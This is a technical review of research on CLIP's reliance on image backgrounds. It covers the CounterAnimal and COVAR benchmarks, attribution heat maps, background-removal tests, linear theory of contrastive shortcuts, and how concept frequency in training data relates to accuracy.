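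CounterAnimal-I can be used to estimate how much the selection exaggerates a model's drop. The CLIP model used to select CounterAnimal and three other ViT-B/32 models, trained on LAION-2B, DataComp and OpenAI's data, all drop by 19.6 to 19.8 points on CounterAnimal-I. On CounterAnimal, the other three drop by 22.2 to 24.2 points and the selecting model by 30.2. Its role in the selection therefore seems to have added about 7 points. The same comparison suggests an effect of about 4 points for ResNet-50, which matches the average of ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 on CounterAnimal but drops 4 points more than that average on CounterAnimal-I.

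The prompt's wording also affected the selection. When Wang and colleagues averaged OpenAI's 80 description templates instead of using "A photo of", the selecting model's drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points. They conclude that the procedure fitted mainly the prompt rather than the model. But the same change reduced the drops of the three other ViT-B/32 models by 3.4 to 5.5 points, so only 2 or 3 points of the reduction look specific to the selecting model. Even with the 80 templates, the selecting model had the largest drop of all the CLIP models. Wang and colleagues accept that the selection fitted the model in a few classes, such as hyenas and beavers.

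Other models' results are better evidence, but they still partly share the problem because all the models are tested on the same photos. If the polar bears on grass happened to be small or blurry, all the models would do worse on them. Results from models closely related to the selecting model also add little evidence, such as the 30.15-point drop for a copy saved slightly later in the same training run. One remedy is to choose the backgrounds using half of the photos and report results on the other half. Another is to collect new photos for the chosen backgrounds.

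### Background counts in LAION

The selection procedure uses only accuracy, so it doesn't show that the hard backgrounds are rare. In the first version of *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used the same accuracy rule but called the two groups "common" and "counter". They later renamed them "easy" and "hard". Other papers still describe the groups by how common they are. *SwordBench* describes them as typical and uncommon habitats, and Zaazou and Thomas call the backgrounds stereotypical and atypical.

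To check the link with frequency, Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B for each class name with a tool called Have I Been Trained, took the 100 closest matches, and counted the photos with each background. They left out cartoons, irrelevant images and photos with ambiguous backgrounds. Their text mentions ten classes, but the published counts cover 44, every class except the iguana.

In 36 of the 44 classes, the easy background is more common than the hard one. Polar bears appear on snow in 17 photos and on grass in one. The hard background is more common in seven classes, and the counts are equal for minks.

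| Reversed class | Photos with easy background | Photos with hard background |
|---|---|---|
| Brambling | 9 (grass) | 17 (sky) |
| Ptarmigan | 13 (snow) | 15 (grass) |
| Arctic fox | 23 (snow) | 26 (grass) |
| Beaver | 6 (water) | 7 (grass) |
| Scorpion | 2 (indoor) | 4 (outdoor) |
| Centipede | 1 (indoor) | 4 (grass) |
| Jaguar | 0 (water) | 3 (tree) |

The samples are very small. In 11 of the 44 classes, the two backgrounds together account for ten photos or fewer, and the flamingo class counts as support because of a single photo. Two of the supporting classes should not count, because their backgrounds don't match those in the benchmark. For vultures, the count compares grass with sky, but the benchmark's easy background is sky and its hard one is trees. For loggerhead turtles, the count uses grass as the hard background, but the benchmark uses ground.

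That leaves 34 supporting classes out of 42. The difference is statistically significant by a simple binomial test in 22 of them and in none of the seven reversals. So the counts favor Wang and colleagues' explanation, if the search results are representative.

The images the search tool returns may not be representative of the training data, because it picks those that match the class name most closely. If it ranks them with a CLIP model, as searches of LAION often do, polar bears on snow could come first because CLIP scores them higher, which would make the check circular. A random sample of images with "polar bear" in the caption would avoid this. Sampling from LAION-400M would also help, since the CLIP model used to select the benchmark's images was trained on that dataset and not on LAION-5B.

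Raw counts also leave out how common a background is among other animals. A model that uses the background as evidence should care about the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{ptarmigan}\mid\text{snow})}{P(\text{ptarmigan}\mid\text{grass})} = \frac{P(\text{snow}\mid\text{ptarmigan})}{P(\text{grass}\mid\text{ptarmigan})}\times\frac{P(\text{grass})}{P(\text{snow})}$$

In the search results, ptarmigans appear on snow slightly less often than on grass (13 against 15), but snow could still be a useful shortcut for recognizing them. If grass were ten times as common as snow in animal photos, a snowy photo would be almost nine times as likely as a grassy one to show a ptarmigan. The same may be true of arctic foxes. Conversely, African hunting dogs appear on grass in 78 photos and near trees in three, but grass may be a poor clue to which animal is in the picture because many other animals also stand on it.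 Testing this would require background counts for all the classes together.

### Later uses of CounterAnimal

Some researchers now use CounterAnimal the way others use Waterbirds. *SwordBench* uses the easy groups of 37 classes for training and the hard groups for testing. Zaazou and Thomas build two-animal tasks in which each animal has only one background in the training photos, then test with the backgrounds swapped. The correlation in both comes from the benchmark's own training photos, so a failure is no longer evidence of a shortcut learned from web data.

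*Debiasing CLIP* stays closer to the original design, with all 1,000 ImageNet names as possible answers. Its stated aim on this dataset is to shrink the accuracy gap between the easy and hard groups. A smaller gap is a good measure of debiasing only to the extent that the backgrounds cause the gap.

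## Are backgrounds the cause of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal?

The backgrounds may not cause all of CLIP's drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal, because photos of the same animal in two places can differ in other ways. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is usually standing. Ptarmigans and arctic foxes are mostly white in winter and brown or gray in summer, so those on grass differ in color from those on snow.

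*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) argues that a fall in accuracy is a poor sign that a model relies on backgrounds, and that most of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal have other causes. Its evidence comes from a method that finds which parts of a photo CLIP used.

### Finding the regions that CLIP used

A ViT-B/16 encoder cuts a picture into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and computes a vector for each one. Agarwal and colleagues sort the patches into seven clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors. In a picture of a swan, one cluster might cover the bird and another the water.

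They then block the encoder's attention to one cluster at a time, so that the image vector can't draw on those patches directly, and measure how far the image's similarity to a class description falls. If $s$ is the original similarity and $s_k$ the similarity with cluster $k$ blocked, the weight of the cluster is

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

Coloring every patch by the weight of its cluster gives a heat map.

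To find the source of an error, the researchers made a heat map for the wrong class that CLIP chose and used a segmentation program, GroundedSAM, to outline the foreground objects. They counted the error as foreground-driven if the heat map overlapped more with the foreground, and as background-driven if it overlapped more with the background. For the foreground-driven errors, they asked the language model GPT-4o whether a person could easily confuse the two classes by appearance. They called errors between such similar classes, like chimpanzee and siamang (a large gibbon), fine-grained confusions.

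The heat maps seem good at locating evidence. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the pixels the maps ranked highest with noise, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell faster than with any other method they compared. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* reports that 41 people preferred these maps to those of three other methods in 91% of comparisons.

The main text describes blocking attention in every layer of the encoder, but the supplement describes blocking it only in the last block, which is faster, so it is unclear which was used. The choice could affect the results because patches exchange information in the earlier layers. By the last block, a patch on the bird may already carry information about the water around it. Blocking the water patches only at that point would leave this information in place and make the background look less important than it is.

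### How much of the gap do background-driven errors explain?

Agarwal and colleagues applied the method to a ViT-B/16, apparently with OpenAI's weights. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones. (Wang and colleagues' accuracies for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 imply error rates of 26.9% and 43.4%, so the two teams may have used different prompts or ways of averaging.) The figure for background-driven errors was almost the same for easy photos (6.2%) as for hard ones (7.3%). Across all the photos, 60.4% of errors were fine-grained confusions.

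The 60.4% must be a share of errors, not photos, because it is larger than either error rate. In a workshop version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues define it as a share of only the foreground-driven errors, so it would equal about 56% of all errors.

It is less certain what the background-driven figures are percentages of. On their poster, Agarwal and colleagues describe these errors as a small fraction of all prediction failures, which suggests that the figures are also shares of errors. But they give 6.7% for the two groups combined, which matches both a plain average of the two shares and an average weighted by the number of photos. Weighting by the number of errors would give 6.8%.

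Fortunately, the answer hardly changes the conclusion:

| | Easy photos | Hard photos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 32.1% | 46.6% | 14.5 points |
| Background-driven, if the figures are shares of errors | 2.0% | 3.4% | 1.4 points |
| Background-driven, if the figures are shares of photos | 6.2% | 7.3% | 1.0 point |

Errors that the method labels background-driven therefore account for only 7% to 10% of the gap, because there are few of them. If the figures are shares of errors, these errors become about 70% more common on the hard backgrounds, compared with 44% for other errors.

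### What a heat map can miss

A heat map shows where the evidence for an answer lies. It doesn't show what CLIP would have answered on another background, and the two can come apart. Here is an example with invented similarities for one polar bear:

| Background | Class description | From the animal | From the background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | "ice bear" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Snow | "brown bear" | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
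| Grass | "ice bear" | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Grass | "brown bear" | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The model classifies the animal correctly on snow but not on grass, because the decision is close and the snow favors the right answer. The method would still label the error on grass foreground-driven, since 95% of the similarity to "brown bear" comes from the animal, and GPT-4o would probably call it a fine-grained confusion. Blocking patches can't reveal the effect of the snow because the grassy picture has no snow to block.

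When CLIP loses a helpful background, we should expect it to confuse similar species. Wang and colleagues found high top-five accuracy on the hard photos, which is consistent with this explanation. The result is equally consistent with the hard photos showing the animals less clearly.

Counting errors also leaves out correct answers that depend on the background. Agarwal and colleagues themselves give the example of a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, which CLIP names correctly by relying on the water. CLIP would get such images in the easy group wrong if their backgrounds changed, so the number of these correct answers matters more for the gap than the number of background-driven errors.

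The outlines may hide some background effects too. Agarwal and colleagues ask GroundedSAM for the named class and for "foreground objects", so that a distracting object counts as foreground. But in CounterAnimal the background is sometimes an object. For dung beetles, the easy background is earth and the hard one is a person's hand. Wang and colleagues report that the accuracy of the model used to select the backgrounds fell from 56.9% on earth to 17.0% on a hand. If the outline includes the hand, an error caused by the hand counts as foreground-driven.

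Waterbirds offers a rough check on the method. Its makers pasted the birds onto new scenes, so the 18-point gap for waterbirds in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* must come from the background. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* reports that, on the Waterbirds images CLIP misclassified, the heat maps put an average of only about 16% of their weight on the background. That is about four times the share an earlier method put there, but it shows that the background can have a large effect even when the heat maps give it little weight.

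### Changing the background in COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR ("controlled variants"), a benchmark that changes the background while trying to keep the object the same. They took 50 photos from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including animals, vehicles and furniture. They used an image-editing model, Emu2, to put the object from each photo on 20 backgrounds, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track. This produced 33,000 images.

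They made 11 altered versions of each of these, for a total of 396,000 images. Four show a smaller object, two show it from other viewpoints, two are flipped (one left to right, one upside down), one is shifted, one is cropped and one is rotated. To make the object smaller, they used Stable Diffusion to paint more scenery around the picture.

Changing only the background of the original photos cut the ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points. Accuracy barely fell for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

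Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP models on COVAR. The table shows some of the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. In every row after the first, the images with new backgrounds were changed further.

| Change | Accuracy | Background-driven errors | Fine-grained confusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% | 43.7% |
| Mirrored left to right | 52.3% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| Rotated | 42.6% | 16.0% | 45.1% |
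| Upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 37.9% |
| Different viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 31.3% |
| Smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 23.7% |

The first row is a useful test of the heat maps because we know what changed. Accuracy fell 23.8 points to 52.2%, so the error rate doubled from about 24% to 48%. If 15.6% of the errors are background-driven, they make up 7.5% of the images. Even if all of them are new, the method attributes less than a third of the additional errors to the background. If the 15.6% is instead a share of all images, the method attributes at most two thirds. The remaining errors came either from background effects that the heat maps missed or from damage caused by the editing.

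Editing could plausibly have damaged the objects, since Emu2 generates a new picture and may blur the scales or feathers that distinguish one species from another. The same 41 people rated the edits 4.86 out of 5 on average for preserving the object, but they may have missed details that matter for choosing among 1,000 classes. Editing may have damaged the slugs and lizards more than the warplanes.

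However, editing damage can't easily explain which wrong answers CLIP gives. On images with railway track backgrounds, its most frequent answers included "bullet train" and "freight car", although COVAR has no class with either name. CLIP labelled a small elephant on a railway track as a freight car, and a barn spider on a beach as a crab. These examples show that backgrounds can lead CLIP to a particular wrong answer, at least on edited images.

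The share of background-driven errors doubles when the object is small. CLIP plausibly uses the surroundings more when the object takes up fewer pixels, but part of the increase may come from the measurement. The supplement describes enlarging the canvas by up to eight times. If that refers to both width and height, an object that filled the original picture would cover only about three of the 196 patches. Seven clusters may not be enough to separate it from the scenery, and an error whose heat map spread over the scenery would count as background-driven. Wang and colleagues removed photos from CounterAnimal in which the animal was too small, which may help explain why the background-driven share is so low there.

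### Removing the background

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the effect of backgrounds more directly by deleting them. They used a segmentation model to split each photo into objects and scenery, placed each piece on a plain gray background, then cropped the picture around it and enlarged it to the normal size. CLIP then classified the piece most likely to be the animal. If backgrounds caused the whole drop in accuracy, deleting them should reduce the drop to about zero.

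As described in the previous section, the drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained. The drop hardly changed for two stronger models, staying at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN data. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds play a part, but that the hard photos may be harder to classify for other reasons.

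They chose the piece for which CLIP gave the correct class the highest probability, which requires knowing the answer. This seems to matter little, because the remaining drop was 8.8 points instead of 8.5 when they chose the piece by how confident five CLIP models were, without using the answer.

The procedure also works well on Waterbirds, where it raised the same model's worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0%. The dataset's own bird outlines gave 96.7%. (The starting accuracy is much higher than in most papers, probably because Rubinstein and colleagues described the classes with the names of all 200 bird species.)

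The remaining drop is only an estimate of how much harder the hard photos are. A segmentation model may do worse on a brown animal in dry grass than on a bird pasted over a lake, and a bad outline would leave the photo hard to classify. Enlarging the animals could have the opposite effect, because if they are smaller in the hard photos, some of the improvement comes from their new size and not from the missing background.

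Even so, this is better evidence than the heat maps, because it measures how the answers change. It suggests that the background explains a little under half of the drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and very little of it for the two stronger models. The 7% to 10% from the heat maps is probably too low for the ViT-B/16, which has a larger drop. Nobody seems to have published both measurements for the same model.

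### The advantage of ImageNet models

Accuracy on CounterAnimal drops less for ImageNet models than for CLIP, perhaps partly because ImageNet models were trained on its classes. This explanation is more plausible if most of CLIP's errors are confusions between similar species. ImageNet models learned to distinguish jaguars from cheetahs using about 1,300 labeled photos per class, while CLIP had to learn the difference from captions that may contain only a general term like "big cat".

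A model that can tell two species apart by their spots needs the background less, so learning the classes better should reduce the drop even if CLIP and ImageNet models learned the same associations with backgrounds. To test this, someone could train a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors with ImageNet's labels and measure its drop on CounterAnimal. If the drop falls to that of ImageNet models with similar accuracy, the labels probably explain the difference. The classifier could also pick up ImageNet's background correlations, so the test should include CounterAnimal-I.

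### An experiment that could settle the question

The most direct test would be to swap the backgrounds of CounterAnimal's own animals. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet models in *Noise or Signal*. They built tools for separating objects from their backgrounds and found that adversarially chosen backgrounds could make models misclassify up to 88% of images whose foregrounds they classified correctly.

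For each class, researchers would cut the animals out of both the easy and the hard photos, and paste every animal onto new scenes of both kinds. Write $A_{eh}$ for the accuracy on animals from easy photos placed on hard backgrounds, and likewise for the other three combinations. The effect of the background is then

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{ee} - A_{eh}) + (A_{he} - A_{hh})\right]$$

and the effect of everything else about the animal, such as its pose, coat and sharpness, is

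$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{ee} - A_{he}) + (A_{eh} - A_{hh})\right]$$

$B$ and $P$ add up exactly to $A_{ee} - A_{hh}$, the drop on the pasted images. Every animal is pasted, including those that stay on their usual kind of background, so the artifacts of pasting affect all four accuracies. If $B$ is close to the whole drop, backgrounds are the cause, as Wang and colleagues claim. If $P$ is much larger than $B$, most of the drop comes from harder photos.

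COVAR already contains enough images for a first test of whether backgrounds cause these errors. Its classes include vultures and polar bears, and its backgrounds include sky, tree branches, snow and grassland. On CounterAnimal, the selecting model was 46 points less accurate on vultures in trees than on vultures in the sky, but a vulture in the sky has its wings spread and one in a tree is usually perched. COVAR shows the same 50 vultures on both backgrounds, all edited by the same program. If accuracy is about equal on the two backgrounds, pose probably explains most of the 46 points.

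## Why can training on image captions teach shortcuts?

Backgrounds explain part of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal, and CLIP's training rewards the use of backgrounds. The model is trained to pick each image's caption out of a batch of 32,768. A blind guess gives a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4. Suppose a model recognizes only snow, and 1% of the captions belong to snowy pictures. For a snowy picture, it can narrow the choice to about 328 captions, which cuts the loss to 5.8. This works even if the captions don't contain the word "snow", as long as the text encoder learns that phrases like "polar bear" and "ski lift" go with snowy pictures.

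Snow can help a model identify polar bears because snow is easy to recognize, while bears in photographs are often small, blurred or half hidden. A model that recognized every bear perfectly wouldn't need the snow. In Ye and colleagues' landbird example, the caption doesn't mention the land, but the model may still learn to match the caption to the land.

### A model with two features

Wang and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem about a very simple version of CLIP. For example, the images could show polar bears ($y=+1$) and brown bears ($y=-1$) on snow ($a=+1$) or grass ($a=-1$). The defining feature $z_1$, the bear's appearance, has a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$. The spurious feature $z_2$, the background, has mean $\mu a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_2$. In training, the background matches the animal ($a=y$) with probability $p$.

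An image and its caption both express the same two numbers, so the caption describes the scene as fully as the picture does. Both encoders are linear, which makes the similarity of image features $z$ and text features $t$ equal to $z^\top M t$ for some matrix $M$. Apart from noise, the simplified loss is the average similarity of the wrong pairs minus that of the right pairs, plus a penalty on large values of $M$:

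$$L(M)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} z_i^\top M t_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i^\top M t_i+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2$$

The first two terms depend on the data only through the covariance $C$ between image features and text features. Setting the derivative to zero gives $M = C/\rho$. With plenty of data, the definition of the features implies

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1+\sigma_1^2 & \mu(2p-1)\\ \mu(2p-1) & \mu^2+\sigma_2^2\end{pmatrix}$$

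The off-diagonal entries create the shortcut because they link snow in the image to "bear" in the caption. They are zero only when $p = 1/2$, that is, when the background is unrelated to the animal.

Now suppose that every polar bear in training is on snow and every brown bear on grass ($p=1$), with $\mu=1.5$, $\sigma_1=1$ and $\sigma_2=0.5$. If the class description has the average features of a polar bear in training, its vector is (1, 1.5). Multiplying by $C$ gives

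$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 2.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4.25\\5.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The model answers "polar bear" when $4.25z_1+5.25z_2$ is above zero. For polar bears on snow, the score averages 12.1 with a standard deviation of 5.0, so the model is right about 99% of the time. For polar bears on grass, the score averages −3.6, and the model is right about 23% of the time.

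(The matrix printed in the paper has $2\mu p-1$ off the diagonal and $1+\sigma_2^2$ in the lower right corner, which match the definition only when $\mu=1$, so the numbers here come from the definition.)

The theorem implies that the error rate on conflicting images is about one half or more if the correlation is nearly perfect and $\mu$ is at least $(\sigma_1^2+2)/2$. With $\sigma_1=1$, that threshold is the 1.5 in the example.

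Wang and colleagues present the theory as evidence that the CLIP objective makes models no more robust than supervised training does. The theorem doesn't show this, because it contains no supervised model. In the example, the most accurate classifier for the training data would weight the background six times as heavily as the animal, since the background varies less. It would get fewer than 1% of the conflicting images right, compared with 23% for the contrastive model.

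### Fine-tuning on colored backgrounds

The comparison with supervised training therefore rests on experiments. For ColoredCOCO, Wang and colleagues put objects from nine classes on colored backgrounds. In the training set, 80% of the images in each class have the background color assigned to that class. In the shifted test set, each object appears on a color assigned to another class. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models with the contrastive loss, using captions that named either the object alone or the object and the background color. They also fine-tuned the image encoder as an ordinary classifier.

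| Encoder | Training | Usual colors | Shifted colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None (zero-shot) | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Captions name the object | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Captions name object and color | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 94.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | None (zero-shot) | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Captions name the object | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Captions name object and color | 97.1% | 1.7% |
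| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Random guessing would score 11%, so most of the fine-tuned models must be using color to predict the wrong class. Training on captions clearly didn't prevent this. But the results don't show that caption training and label training are equally bad, since ViT-B/16 scored about 20 points higher with object captions than with labels, while ResNet-50 scored lower.

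Naming the color didn't help either. In the linear model, we should expect this when the class description doesn't mention a background, because such a description uses only the first column of $C$, and naming the background in the captions changes only the second.

Before fine-tuning, the colors changed CLIP's zero-shot results by less than 2 points. CLIP therefore learned the shortcut from the small colored dataset, just as classifiers trained on Waterbirds learn theirs from Waterbirds. The experiment shows that training with this loss can produce a shortcut, but not that CLIP learned this one from web captions.

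CLIP's text encoder might have understood the captions poorly. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues trained models on colored handwritten digits and replaced the captions with exact codes for the digit and the color. They tested 24 combinations of the number of classes, the strength of the color correlation and the share of labels that matched the digit. When they reversed the correlation between digit and color, the accuracy of the contrastive and supervised models never differed by more than about 4 percentage points. In one two-class setting, where the digit predicted the label 75% of the time and the color 90%, accuracy was 16.4% for contrastive training and 17.1% for supervised training.

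However, the two methods were nearly the same by design. With exact codes, the contrastive objective becomes two classification tasks, one for the digit and one for the color. The codes also leave out everything that distinguishes one handwritten 7 from another, and captions may be useful because they include such details.

### How captions could reduce reliance on backgrounds

*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two features and simplified loss to argue that contrastive training improves robustness. In its example of cows on grass, the cows vary a lot in shape and color, while the grass looks much the same everywhere. A supervised classifier can rely on the grass because it only has to separate cows from other classes. Contrastive training also has to separate one cow picture from another,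 and the grass is little use for that. The variation among cows appears in the covariance matrix as $\sigma_1^2$, which raises the weight on the animal.

They show that the contrastive model gets 69% of conflicting images right when $\sigma_1=1$. For supervised training, they cite a 2020 proof by Sagawa and colleagues that accuracy on those images is at most one third.

Both theorems assume full captions, so a different assumption must explain why one model does worse than chance on conflicting images and the other does better. Xue and colleagues fix the background's mean at $\mu=1$, the same as the animal's, while Wang and colleagues require a stronger background. Xue and colleagues also use a class description with no background in it, whereas Wang and colleagues define the description as the average features of the class, although a step in their proof leaves the background out.

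The table below shows the worked example under different versions of these assumptions, with every animal on its usual background in training. "Class only" means that captions include "polar bear" but don't describe the individual animal.

| Background mean | Captions | Class description | Weights (animal, background) | Background agrees | Background conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Full | Includes usual background | 4.25, 5.25 | 99% | 23% |
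| 1.5 | Full | Animal alone | 2, 1.5 | 98% | 45% |
| 1.5 | Class only | Animal alone | 1, 1.5 | 99% | 16% |
| 1 | Full | Animal alone | 2, 1 | 93% | 69% |
| 1 | Class only | Animal alone | 1, 1 | 96% | 50% |

The model uses the background in every row. With full captions and a description of the animal alone, accuracy on conflicting images falls below 50% once $\mu$ exceeds about 1.41. Neither group takes its value of $\mu$ from real photographs, so we can't tell from the theory whether CLIP is above or below that threshold.

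The wording of the captions matters about as much as the strength of the background. Shortening the captions to just the class name lowers accuracy on conflicting images from 45% to 16% in one comparison and from 69% to 50% in another. Xue and colleagues prove a general version of this result and also say that describing variation in the background makes almost no difference. So a caption like "thin polar bear with a scarred nose" should help more than "polar bear on fresh snow".

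They also describe a second way in which captions could help. If pictures of ski resorts show bare trees and the captions mention them, the model can learn that trees aren't always green, even if every picture in the "tree" class shows a green one. In their mathematical model, this works only if captions mention enough of what else is in the picture. If a spurious feature is ten times as strong as the defining one, there are 10,000 classes, and features are a third as strong in other classes' images as in their own, the formula requires captions to mention each of the other features at least 36% of the time. Accuracy is at most 50% below that threshold and 100% above it. Alt-text like "sun snow dog" probably falls well short of 36%.

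The experiments fit the theory, but they are small. On digits with red or blue backgrounds, contrastive training beat supervised training only when the simulated captions specified which variant of the digit was shown. On two sets of captioned photographs, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, replacing the captions with class labels reduced robustness. The researchers trained only a small network on top of frozen encoders for that test. They measured robustness on altered versions of ImageNet, so the result isn't specific to backgrounds.

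### Is it the captions or the images?

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested whether captions make models more robust when the images stay the same. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one ResNet-50 on these captions with CLIP's loss and another on the class labels.

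More accurate models usually do better on shifted test sets, so the researchers measured "effective robustness". This is a model's accuracy on the shifted set minus the accuracy expected from ImageNet models that do equally well on ordinary ImageNet. The caption models and label models followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used about 15 million Flickr images. They first trained an encoder on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of them whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on all the captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. They conclude that CLIP is robust almost entirely because its training images are more diverse, and that captions help only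 by making such images easy to collect.

Xue and colleagues dispute that the images are the only cause. Their theory predicts that bare class names should make the model less robust, but one of Fang and colleagues' results counts against this. Replacing the Flickr text with "A photo of a [class]" raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5% without changing the robustness trend. However, the Flickr text may not be rich in the sense the theory needs, because some of it adds words without describing the object. For example, one photograph of a rocking chair is titled "SILENT ROCKER", and its description says that somebody's mother has left the building.

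The emphasis on data also fits the two-feature model, where the correlation $p$ is a property of the training set. In the second row of the table, accuracy on conflicting images would rise from 45% to 62% if 80% of the animals, rather than all of them, were on their usual background. Finding real values of $p$ would require counting how often features appear together in datasets such as LAION.

Later work also suggests that the training images matter, but that more variety doesn't always help. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six web sources and found that no source was best on every shifted test set. Models trained on a mix of Flickr and LAION data had robustness between that of models trained on either source alone. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) used controlled training sets and found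 that CLIP needs to see diverse image domains before it can generalize to new ones.

Fang and colleagues didn't test shortcuts directly. They used sketches, artworks and newly collected photographs, among other shifts. The closest test is ObjectNet, which varies the background at random but also varies the objects' rotation and the viewpoint. A model could do well on all of these sets and still need snow in the image to recognize a polar bear.

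### Newer theory

In the linear model, leaving the background out of the captions doesn't remove the shortcut. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a different result for more flexible encoders. At the minimum of a loss related to CLIP's, the image vector depends only on features that the captions consistently report correctly. If captions mentioned bears but never snow, the encoder would ignore the snow.

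Cai and colleagues' proof assumes that the image fully determines every feature, that every combination of features can occur, and that training reaches the best possible solution. Under those conditions, the encoder can always recognize the bear without the snow. A real encoder makes mistakes, and its training data may include very few polar bears on grass, so the snow can still help it identify the bear. Cai and colleagues also note that their loss and CLIP's may have different minima.

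In their simulations, a small network trained on the image vectors failed to predict the values of omitted features when the features were independent, but partly succeeded when they were correlated. Leaving out features whose distribution later changed improved accuracy on the changed data, but leaving out features that a task needed made the model worse at that task.

Cai and colleagues also counted words in LAION-400M captions. On average, each color word on their list appears in 2.16% of captions, and each object word in 1.63%. These figures don't measure how often captions omit a color or object that is in the image, because they are percentages of all captions, including those for images without that color or object.

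Captions can also teach shortcuts when they are too similar to each other. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (Gao, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies chest X-rays, where a report such as "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) is true of many images in a batch. CLIP's loss still treats only one report as correct for each image. If $m$ reports fit an image equally well, a model that uses only their meaning can't get the loss below $\ln m$. To go lower, it has to use something else that links the image to its own report, such as a marker on the film or a habit of wording.

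When researchers trained a model on X-rays, its accuracy at locating an enlarged heart fell from 39% to 21% late in training, even though the loss kept improving. The model's attention had moved from the heart to markers and medical devices. The researchers reproduced the underlying training failures with synthetic pictures of simple objects, so the cause isn't specific to X-rays.

Gao and colleagues expect the problem to almost disappear with web data because they assume that web captions are mostly specific to one image. That assumption needs checking for short alt-text. If one caption in 10,000 fitted a given image by chance, a batch of 32,768 would contain about three other captions that fit the image as well as its own does.

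## Do concept counts in pretraining data predict CLIP's errors?

Whether CLIP learns a shortcut should depend on how often two things, such as polar bears and snow, appear together in its training data. Pairs are hard to count in hundreds of millions of images, so researchers often count single concepts instead.

### Counting single concepts

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counts how often each of 4,029 concepts appears in several image-caption datasets, including LAION-400M. The concepts are class names from standard test sets and nouns from captions and prompts.

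For each concept, they first searched the captions, after reducing words to their dictionary form so that "tigers" counts as "tiger". For names with several words, they looked for captions that contained all the words in any order. Then they ran RAM++, a program that tags images with concepts from a list, and accepted a tag only when its probability was above 0.7. The final count includes only the image-caption pairs where both the caption and the image matched.

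They compared these counts with the zero-shot accuracy of ten CLIP models. Average accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count $f$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \alpha + \beta \log_{10} f$$

The table shows average accuracy on concepts with different counts. CC-3M and CC-12M are web collections of about 3 and 12 million pairs.

| Model | Count of 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
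|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CC-3M | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| ViT-B/16, CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 47.4% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

For the two LAION models, accuracy is about 6 points higher for each tenfold increase in the count. At that rate, a gain of 18 points would take a thousand times as many examples, which is the "exponential data" of the title. But the table compares different concepts, so it doesn't show how accuracy would change if someone added photos of one concept.

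The first column shows how rough the counts are. The LAION models do slightly better on concepts with a count of zero than on those with a count of 1 to 10, so the search probably missed many examples. Udandarao and colleagues left the zeros out of their main plots because of this noise, and found the same trend when they included them.

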